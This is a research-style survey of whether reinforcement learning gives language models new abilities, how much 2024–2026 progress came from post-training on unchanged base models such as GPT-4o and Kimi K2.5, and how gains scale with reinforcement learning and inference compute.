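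Reinforcement learning may still be able to produce new abilities. DeepMind's Go programs became far better than any human by learning from wins and losses, which provide about one bit of information per game. The rules of Go determine which moves are good, so the programs could find them by playing. Mathematics and programming may be partly like this. Yue and colleagues think that language models differ from Go programs because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves. A language model can only explore usefully near what its base model would write, since almost anything else is nonsense and earns no reward.

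### Replies to Yue and colleagues

The runs may have been too short, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could eventually surpass the base model. In their own run, pass@256 fell at every measurement, but the run reused a small set of problems. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps take the model through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. The model's score on those problems kept rising after its held-out score had nearly stopped, which looks like overfitting. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for more than twenty times as many steps but reports only 1.6 passes through its data, so a long run on varied problems may behave quite differently. Yue and colleagues also found that collecting 32 attempts per problem during training, instead of 8, improved results when the model was allowed many attempts, although it still ended up behind the base model.

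*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026) accepts that reinforcement learning gets its signal only from problems the model can sometimes solve. But it argues, with theory and experiments, that getting better at small solvable sub-tasks lets the model assemble long solutions that the base model did not contain.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could work. If a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row and a base model gets each step right half the time, the model will solve it about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 12% of the time, and 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. By the pass@k test this is a new ability, even though the model could already do each step. The argument probably applies best to long tasks, and most of the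 problems in the 2025 tests were not long.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) accepts much of the diagnosis. The problems that most need new kinds of reasoning are the ones on which every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing from them in standard training. The paper argues that a curriculum can get around this by controlling which problems the model practises and when, for instance by moving to harder ones as the model improves. A problem far out of reach at the start may then be within reach by the time the model has to learn from it.

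The order of training problems matters because a model gets almost no signal from problems it rarely solves. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the developer collects attempts in groups of 8, only 0.8% of the groups will contain a success. If practice on easier problems first raises the rate to one in 20, about a third of the groups will.

These replies leave the dispute largely unresolved. The 2025 results come from plain reinforcement learning on small models, with one exchange per problem and no tools. The 2026 papers argue that the limit found there comes from that recipe, not from reinforcement learning itself. Neither position establishes how often frontier developers' training moves the limit. Interconnects, which favours the view that post-training draws out existing behaviour, adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that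 it appeared in the pretraining data.

### Telling a new ability from a more reliable one

The full pass@k curve is the best single measurement if both models get the same problems and the same number of attempts. If the curve rises only at small k, the model has become more reliable. If it also rises at the largest k, the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve in that many attempts. A list of the problems each model solved also helps, because a stable total can hide losses and gains. Someone also has to check that the successes are real, by reading the reasoning or by using problems that a guess cannot solve.

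Researchers can remove more of the doubt with artificial tasks, such as number puzzles, in which they control the component skills and how those skills combine. They can train a model on the components, then test it on combinations they know it has not practised. However, number puzzles are very different from research or software engineering.

No absolute line separates a rare ability from an absent one. As Yue and colleagues concede, even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Any claim about what a base model can do therefore depends on a budget of attempts, and the sensible budget is one that a developer would pay for. On a short mathematics problem, 256 attempts cost little. One attempt at a long agent task may take a million output tokens, according to a guess in the Oxford essay, so 256 attempts would take 256 million. Such testing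 is therefore most expensive on the tasks that matter most for automating research.

### What the dispute means for headroom

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, the base model's pass@k at a large k gives a rough ceiling for what the training can achieve. In Yue and colleagues' experiments with six algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt score on held-out competition problems always remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A better algorithm could in principle close much of that gap without new abilities or a new base model. Further improvement would need another source. In the same experiments, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised a small model above its base at every number of attempts, but distillation of this kind requires a stronger model to learn from.

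Better reliability is valuable even without new capabilities. When a program can check the answer, raising a success rate from 1% to 50% cuts the expected number of attempts from 100 to 2, which frees chips for other work. When nothing can check the answer, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is nearly useless, because nobody knows which attempt to keep. Much AI research is like this, since judging whether an idea is good can take a long experiment. Better reliability alone could therefore speed up a feedback loop considerably, for as long as reliability kept improving.

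If training can also combine skills into new abilities, the ceiling rises as the model improves, and a single base model could remain useful for much longer. It would still have limits, because a model can't assemble a solution from steps it never produces, and a larger or better base model would probably supply more of those steps. Interconnects similarly describes stronger base models as better starting points for reinforcement learning. On this view, new pretraining runs remain valuable but become less urgent.

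Headroom may also be limited to fewer skills than a single number suggests. The Oxford essay guesses that reinforcement learning improves models a lot in the areas where developers apply it and much less elsewhere, whereas pretraining improved them on thousands of topics at once. R1-Zero fits this pattern, with a high mathematics score but 12.2% on code editing, although some of the contrast comes from its lack of ordinary fine-tuning. If the essay is right, longer training alone would not produce a better researcher. The developer would also need suitable problems and graders for each skill that research requires.

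## What was gained on unchanged base models, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, several developers each released a series of models built on one base model. The scores of those models show roughly how much a model can improve in practice without new pretraining, but it is hard to tell which models share a base. DeepSeek and Cursor have published this information for their models, and an OpenAI employee disclosed it for one model in an interview. For most others, outsiders have to infer it from prices, release dates and each model's knowledge.

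### DeepSeek and Cursor

DeepSeek provides the clearest case because it trained V3 and R1 from the same published base and released them a month apart. R1 scored about twice as high as V3 in competition mathematics but only a little higher at fixing bugs in real software. Because they share a base, the whole difference comes from post-training and the much longer answers it produced.

Cursor announced Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Particle's *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer called Fynn found an internal name referring to Kimi K2.5 in the responses from Cursor's servers, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot confirmed the link in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted, and Rush's summary for Cursor,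 *A technical report on Composer 2*, names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Without Fynn's discovery, most people would probably have taken Composer 2 for a wholly new model, which is a reason for caution about any proprietary model whose developer has said nothing about its base.

The step from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 is poor evidence of what can be gained on an unchanged base, because Cursor continued pretraining on code before it started reinforcement learning. Rush reports that the better the model became at predicting text in that phase, the better the later reinforcement learning worked. Any advantage Composer 2 has over Kimi K2.5 therefore reflects both the extra pretraining and the reinforcement learning. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base, with the rest coming from Cursor's own training.

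Comparing Composer 2 with Composer 2.5 is a cleaner test, since both started from the same checkpoint. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and reported a gain of 11 percentage points on CursorBench, the company's own benchmark. The new model scored 63.2%, close to the 64.8% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It also gained 6 points on SWE-Bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, and 7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work.

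Even Composer 2.5's base may not have stayed completely fixed. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe again, including the further pretraining on code, and did not disclose the data. Improvements to that pretraining could account for some of the gain. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of Composer 2.5's total compute at 85%, but does not separate further pretraining from reinforcement learning.

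### OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI said in a podcast that the full-size GPT-4.1 was "a mid-train", a "freshness update" on an older pretrained model. That older model was almost certainly GPT-4o. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano had new pretraining runs.

Experiments on how models pass traits to each other support this. Researchers gave one model a preference for a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers. The second model usually picked up the preference only if the two had started from the same weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other this way, which would be surprising if OpenAI had pretrained them separately.

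OpenAI staff have made no comparable statement about the reasoning models o1 and o3. Outsiders assume that OpenAI built them on GPT-4o's base, or on GPT-4.1's refreshed version of it. The assumption is reasonable, because OpenAI was still using the older base for its main non-reasoning model when it released o3, also in April 2025. It also fits a claim by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), who wrote in *TPUv7* for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that, as of November 2025, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o. They gave no source, and they made the point to praise Google's chips, which is reason for some caution. They presumably left out GPT-4.5, which was certainly a new and much larger base, because OpenAI never deployed it widely.

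It is harder to tell whether GPT-5, released in August 2025, used an existing base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a model smaller than GPT-4.5, but that smaller model could have been new. Fifteen months had passed since GPT-4o, and a new pretraining run at that size would have cost OpenAI relatively little. It would also have let the company adopt a year of architecture improvements, such as more efficient handling of long inputs. For these reasons, some observers thought it very unlikely that GPT-5 still used GPT-4o's base.

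Later tests of what the models know moved opinion the other way. Outsiders asked each model about people who had died in particular months and plotted its accuracy by month, which gives a rough picture of how much text from each period OpenAI had trained it on. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all do badly on late 2023 and better on early 2024, as expected if OpenAI had continued training an old base model on newer text. But a new pretraining run on the same old text, followed by the same newer text, could produce much the same curve, so the test is better evidence that the models share training data than that they share weights.

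### Whether GPT-5.2 had a new base

The same kind of evidence counts against the idea that OpenAI kept one base model until GPT-5.5. OpenAI's prices and knowledge cutoffs (the dates it gives for the end of its models' training data) changed at GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and again at GPT-5.5.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
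| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | August 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | $5 | $30 |

With GPT-5.2, the cutoff moved forward by eleven months, the price rose by 40%, and the dip for late 2023 disappeared. Some outsiders conclude that GPT-5.2 had a new, somewhat larger base model, which OpenAI could now run because it had servers with about twice the memory. They add that OpenAI would have wanted to try a new architecture at a moderate size before committing to GPT-5.5.

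Others point out that leaks and press accounts treat GPT-5.5 as the first new base, and that a mid-training refresh can move a knowledge cutoff without a new pretraining run, as GPT-4.1 showed. GPT-5.2 also knows strangely little about the period from mid-2024 to mid-2025, which suggests that a refresh went wrong, whichever base model it used. Press reports in late 2025 described OpenAI pretraining projects called Shallotpeat and Garlic. People have tried to match these to GPT-5.2 and its successors, but the matches are rumour, and the projects may just as well have been steps towards GPT-5.5.

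OpenAI seems to have made a substantial change at GPT-5.2, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it was a new pretraining run or heavy mid-training. GPT-5.2 through GPT-5.4 look more like a single lineage, because the knowledge cutoff didn't change and GPT-5.4's higher price came with a context window more than twice as long.

There is even less evidence about whether Anthropic kept the same base model between releases. The company's chief executive credited most of the gains in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 to post-training, but that could be true even if Anthropic had also updated the base model. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic trained the later Claude 4.5 models on several kinds of chip, which does not settle whether it started from new weights.

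The table grades each case. Its last column lists changes other than reinforcement learning, because each can raise a score.

| Models | Do they share a base? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Yes, documented by the developer | Much longer answers |
| Composer 2 and 2.5 | Yes, same starting checkpoint; further pretraining may differ | Training data for that phase undisclosed |
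| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Almost certainly; an employee described the method but did not name the base | Newer text, through mid-training |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | Probably, by inference | Longer reasoning; possibly newer text |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | Probably, by inference | Extended thinking |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Disputed | Longer reasoning; possibly size and architecture |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Disputed, with some evidence against | Newer text; possibly size |
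| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Probably, by inference | Longer context |

### What GPT-5.5 added

The evidence that GPT-5.5 has a new base is better than the evidence that the models before it did not. Before the release, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the journalist Kantrowitz asked Brockman about a model code-named Spud, which became GPT-5.5. Brockman answered, "I think of Spud as a new base, as a new pre-train," and said that about two years of research had gone into it. At least one commentator suspected from the words "I think of" that Spud might be an old base with an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. That reading is strained, because Brockman had just explained that pretraining produces a new base model on which OpenAI builds everything else, and that reinforcement learning and the final polishing come afterwards.

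Brockman did not say which earlier models shared a base. The wording "first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5" comes from The Next Web, which gave no source for it. The word "fully" also allows for a partial retraining at GPT-5.2.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.4 on these tests, among others.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points |
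|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 27.1% | 35.4% | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 75.1% | 82.7% | 7.6 |
| Expert-SWE, coding tasks that take people about 20 hours | 68.5% | 73.1% | 4.6 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, easier problems | 47.6% | 51.7% | 4.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified, operating a computer | 75.0% | 78.7% | 3.7 |
| CyberGym, computer security | 79.0% | 81.8% | 2.8 |
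| GDPval, office work in 44 occupations | 83.0% | 84.9% | 1.9 |
| BrowseComp, finding information online | 82.7% | 84.4% | 1.7 |
| Toolathlon, using many software tools | 54.6% | 55.6% | 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, fixing real software | 57.7% | 58.6% | 0.9 |

The median gain is a little over 3 points, which is modest for two years of research. Composer 2.5 gained 7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in sixty days without a new base model, about as much as GPT-5.5, which had a new base, gained over GPT-5.4 on the same test. The two comparisons start from different scores, so a point may not represent the same improvement in each.

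Longer reasoning doesn't explain GPT-5.5's gains. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the three coding tests while using fewer tokens and producing each token just as fast. Earlier reasoning models needed far more text to get their gains. But GPT-5.5 has twice GPT-5.4's price per token, so a customer only breaks even if it does the same job in half the tokens. OpenAI says most users of its coding agent Codex get better results with fewer tokens, but its launch post doesn't give the size of the saving, which a comparison at equal compute would need.

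The modest gain may also reflect timing more than the quality of the base. GPT-5.4 came after months of reinforcement learning on its lineage, while GPT-5.5 was the first release on a new one. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the release would be "an early version of what we have coming" and that OpenAI would do much more of each training step. Just after the launch, in Kantrowitz (2026), *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats*, he called it "a beginning point". Some outsiders think that OpenAI deliberately gives each new base just enough reinforcement learning to overtake its predecessor, then adds more in later versions, so that the public never sees a big jump. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If they are right, GPT-5.5 had very little reinforcement learning and GPT-5.4 had a lot, so the difference between them understates what the new base can do.

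Distillation could bias the comparison the other way. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 partly on GPT-5.4's outputs, some of GPT-5.5's performance would come from GPT-5.4's post-training. DeepSeek did something similar with V4, distilling the final version from specialist models it had trained with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI still appears to be building larger base models. SemiAnalysis, an outside source, claims in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that the company has overcome its pretraining problems and is working on a much larger model code-named Doug.

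### What METR's time horizons add

Benchmark scores are hard to compare over two years because tests saturate and developers replace them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, uses a longer-lasting measure called the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. With the full 20% cut, GPT-5's horizon would be about 171 minutes and Opus 4.5's about 256, so the correction is small compared with the growth since GPT-4.

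According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 17 times as long as GPT-4's, which training scale alone can hardly explain. But the comparison doesn't isolate gains on an unchanged base. The two models have different bases from different companies, and a base can improve through better data and architecture without getting any bigger. The time horizon also measures the model together with its scaffold, and scaffolds improved a good deal over the same period.

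A comparison within one lineage would be more informative, but the obvious ones have problems. The horizon grew about fivefold in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, or a little over fourfold after the largest possible correction. But Opus is a different and more expensive line than Sonnet, so Anthropic probably changed the model's size as well as its training. The horizon stops being a usable measure in 2026, because METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and says that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Outsiders also believe that Mythos Preview has a larger base model than any earlier Claude.

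### How much to credit to a fixed base

In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large base model with comparatively little reinforcement learning, and GPT-5, a smaller model with a great deal of it. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, despite using less training compute. This is good evidence that post-training improved frontier capabilities more than a larger base model did that year.

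The larger base may still have been worth training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 as much reinforcement learning as GPT-5 because reinforcement learning on a bigger model needs more experiments and compute. Anthropic was ahead on coding at the time, and OpenAI was in a hurry. A GPT-4.5 with that much reinforcement learning might have been better than either model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that companies have to divide limited compute between pretraining, post-training and inference. According to Transformer, that trade-off did not favour pretraining in the year before GPT-5. On this view, developers kept using old bases because improving them took less compute than training bigger ones, and they would return to bigger ones when the trade-off changed.

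Cursor's Composer models are a second example of post-training making up for size. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes it as probably smaller than proprietary models of comparable ability. Composer 2.5 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7 on CursorBench. However, CursorBench is Cursor's own test, and Cursor trained the model in an imitation of its own scaffold, so the result shows only that a smaller base can catch up in one narrow field when the developer concentrates on that field. Cursor's team still found many cases in which Composer 2 lacked intelligence or coherence, though it expected more training to help.

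Most of OpenAI's improvement in mathematics, science questions and programming between GPT-4o in May 2024 and the end of 2025 probably came without a new base model. This estimate is fairly safe up to o3 in April 2025, since even people who think GPT-5 had a new base mostly accept that o1 and o3 did not. From August 2025 it depends on models whose base is disputed. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also used GPT-4o's base, OpenAI's main models shared one base for about eighteen months. For Anthropic, the evidence supports a similar estimate only up to early 2025, and for other companies it is too weak to support one.

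That credit should be reduced for two reasons. First, about half of the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared only when the model wrote longer answers. If other reasoning models are similar, about half of their gain requires extra compute at every use, and on a fixed stock of chips that part is worth much less than an improvement in the weights. Second, OpenAI's base model did change in at least one respect. GPT-4.1 needed newer text to keep its knowledge current, and reinforcement learning on mathematics would not have supplied that knowledge.

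It is probably a mistake to look for the exact percentage of progress that came from post-training. Rush's finding that a better-pretrained model gains more from reinforcement learning means that the two kinds of training multiply each other's effect. If a developer doubles the quality of its base and doubles what post-training gets out of it, the result is four times better, and there is no correct way to say which doubling produced the extra gain. The historical record can show that developers improved their models a lot without a new base, but not how much more they would have improved them with one. The release of GPT-5.5 only began to provide evidence on that.

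## How the gains grow with training and inference compute

Developers can improve a system without changing its base model by using more compute for reinforcement learning or for each answer. How much they can improve it this way depends on the gain from each further increase in compute. Researchers outside the companies have measured these gains fairly well for inference compute, but for reinforcement learning they have had to rely on a few published charts and some much smaller experiments.

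### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and everything it writes becomes input for what comes next, so it can split a problem into parts, find a mistake and start again. Companies usually offer this as an effort setting. The model produces its tokens one after another, so ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as long.

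A system can also make many attempts at a problem and choose one. Running them in parallel takes more chips but little more time. Choosing is the hard part. If a program can check answers, one correct attempt is enough. If not, the system can take the most common answer, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This works when the wrong answers differ. If 30% of attempts are right and 40% make the same mistake, more attempts make the system more likely to choose the wrong answer. A verifier can rate the attempts instead, but its errors limit the gain.

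Search develops several partial solutions, scores them, and uses the remaining compute on the most promising. Older chess programs did this with a separate algorithm that called the model on many positions. Reasoning models can do some of it within the text they generate. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small chess models to write out candidate lines of play before choosing a move. During reinforcement learning, the models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

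Developers also combine these methods in systems that are close to scaffolds. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a mode in which several copies of the Muse Spark model reason in parallel and work together on an answer. Meta reports that this performs better than a single agent thinking for longer, at a similar response time, and that the mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

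### What a hundredfold increase buys

Scores tend to rise by equal amounts each time inference compute is multiplied by the same factor, so they form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. That line is the middle of an S-curve, because no score can exceed 100%.

The philosopher Toby Ord found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that a hundredfold increase in inference compute typically raises a model's test score from about 20% to about 80%. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase, or 9 for each doubling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed this slope on AIME mathematics problems, and so did several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Scores for some other combinations of model and test rise more slowly or level off below 80%.

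Ord attributes more of the gain to longer reasoning than Ho and Berg do. They attribute Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain about equally to training and extended thinking. In Ord's chart of Epoch AI's data, training alone raises the score only slightly, and most of the rise comes from the model writing about 30 times as much text. The difference may come partly from the units, since Ord compares scores directly and Ho and Berg converted them into pretraining compute.

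### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

Ord's case starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. One plots accuracy on AIME problems against reinforcement learning compute, and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord later found a version with relative values, which confirmed that both axes cover a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

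The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% would take four of them, or 10,000 times the compute, compared with 100 times for inference. The figure of 10,000 is slightly high, though the difference is small on a logarithmic scale. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points each, and at that rate a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times the compute. A second OpenAI chart, from the launch of o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which gives about 7,400 times.

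Comparing o1 with o3 also tests Ord's rule without relying on reading slopes. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore had about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA, but this is weaker support because Ord did not know how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had received. He inferred a tenfold increase from the rule itself, and GPT-5 may also have had a different base model.

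Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute would match one step in the GPT series, where each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference, or three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching a GPT-sized step would take six, or about 1,000,000 times the compute. This figure is much less certain than the 10,000, because it depends on a conversion from other systems as well as on the slopes.

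In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord attributes the poor returns to how little a model learns from a right-or-wrong grade. Each grade provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model already succeeds in 99% of attempts, a grade provides about 0.08 bits on average, so making a reliable model more reliable takes far more attempts. Training on longer tasks makes the problem worse because each grade takes more tokens. Graders that give partial credit could provide more information, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

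### Why the early gains were nearly free

Reinforcement learning improved models a lot in 2024 and 2025 despite scaling this badly. Ord attributes this to developers starting with almost no reinforcement learning compute. According to Epoch AI, most language models until about September 2024 used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. At that ratio, a developer could multiply post-training compute by ten and raise the total by only about 9%.

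The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows what a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning does to the total.

| RL compute before the increase | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each row gives the same improvement. In the first row, the developer uses an extra 0.09 of a pretraining run and gets a model that needs only a third as many tokens for the same result. This saves compute overall if inference would otherwise have used more than about 0.14 of a pretraining run, which is very little for a popular product. In the third row, the same improvement takes nine pretraining runs' worth of compute, so it saves compute overall only if inference would otherwise have used more than about 13.5 runs' worth before the developer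 replaced the model.

DeepSeek was near the top of the table in January 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart showing about equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so xAI had apparently reached the third row.

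Ord estimated in November 2025 that the field had raised reinforcement learning compute about a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds to a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Ord calculated that improving it by as much as one GPT generation through reinforcement learning would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres of that size and using five years of the world's electricity. Using 500,000 instead of a million would halve these requirements, but the step would still be infeasible.

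### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting the model make productive use of longer outputs. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do some tasks that it couldn't otherwise do with any amount of inference, and the exchange rate doesn't include that benefit.

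Epoch AI's main objection is that Ord's data are limited. He estimated slopes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and small details of training can change a slope. This objection holds, because all the charts come from one company, cover one kind of mathematics problem and date from the first year of reasoning models. Epoch AI also objected that the charts' axes were unlabelled, but that complaint is weaker because Ord had already found the labelled version.

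Better algorithms can also make performance rise faster with training compute. Khatri and colleagues compared their recipe, ScaleRL, with several published ones, and Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. OpenAI had little reason to optimise its reinforcement learning for o1 and o3 while it was such a small part of the cost. Epoch AI expects developers have since found large improvements, mostly through better and more varied environments.

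A better slope matters much more than a one-time reduction in compute. If a new method reaches every score with half the compute, the developer gains about 4.5 points once, at Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase. If the method doubles the slope, every later tenfold increase adds 30 points instead of 15. Reinforcement learning would then scale as well as inference does, and a GPT-sized step would take about 1,000 times more reinforcement learning compute instead of 1,000,000. If reinforcement learning already used as much compute as pretraining, that would still multiply total training compute by about 500. Epoch AI's objection therefore makes a few more large gains look feasible, but not a GPT-sized step through reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI also notes that Khatri and colleagues worked at much smaller scales than o1 and o3.

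### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord also argued that inference is a lasting cost because users pay for it every time. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 to run on the first AI able to do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

Epoch AI's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, nearly nine times fewer. Each token cost more, though, so the dollar cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

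Costs fall because developers can train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, run the same model more efficiently, buy better chips, and train models to reason more briefly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the length of the answer and to how often the model solves that problem. An answer to a problem that the model gets right 90% of the time receives nine times the penalty of an equally long answer to one that it gets right 10% of the time. This encourages brief answers on easy problems and leaves room to explore on hard ones. Meta also penalized thinking time when training Muse Spark. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then solved the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers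 again and improved further.

Some of these savings may be smaller than they look. Epoch AI warns that small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. It also warns that below some size, a model probably can't be a good general agent however a developer trains it. And a feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips couldn't use any savings that come from better hardware.

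The falling price weakens Ord's point about persistence more than his point about the frontier. Last year's best capability becomes cheap, but the newest capability still needs long outputs at full price. A developer running AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could therefore run many more copies of a system equivalent to a given model each year. Reaching the next increase in capability through longer reasoning does not become cheaper.

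### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

By 2026, researchers had run experiments designed to measure what Ord had to infer. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems, mostly a model of 8 billion parameters. They found that the success rate R on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve in the compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

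Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, it scores about 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million. The first two of these tenfold increases add about 16 points each, which looks like a straight line on a log scale, and the third adds about 3.

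When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, it closely predicted the result at 100,000. They found that the ceiling depends on the recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, as did changing the formula that turns grades into weight updates. Several other popular techniques mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A recipe that looked better at small scale could be worse at large scale, which is a reason to distrust short experiments in this field.

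Microsoft AI and Meta have since reported log-linear gains at larger scale. Microsoft AI reported them over thousands of training steps. Meta reported them for Muse Spark in both average score on training problems and pass@16, and accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. Neither result contradicts Ord, who also describes log-linear gains and claims that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. Testing that figure would require knowing how many points each tenfold increase in compute added, but Meta plotted its gains against training steps.

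Training steps are a poor substitute for compute because later steps can use far more of it than early ones. Microsoft AI repeatedly doubled the cap on each attempt's length, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so a step near the end could use up to 16 times as many tokens as one near the beginning. Gains that look linear when plotted against steps might not look linear when plotted against compute.

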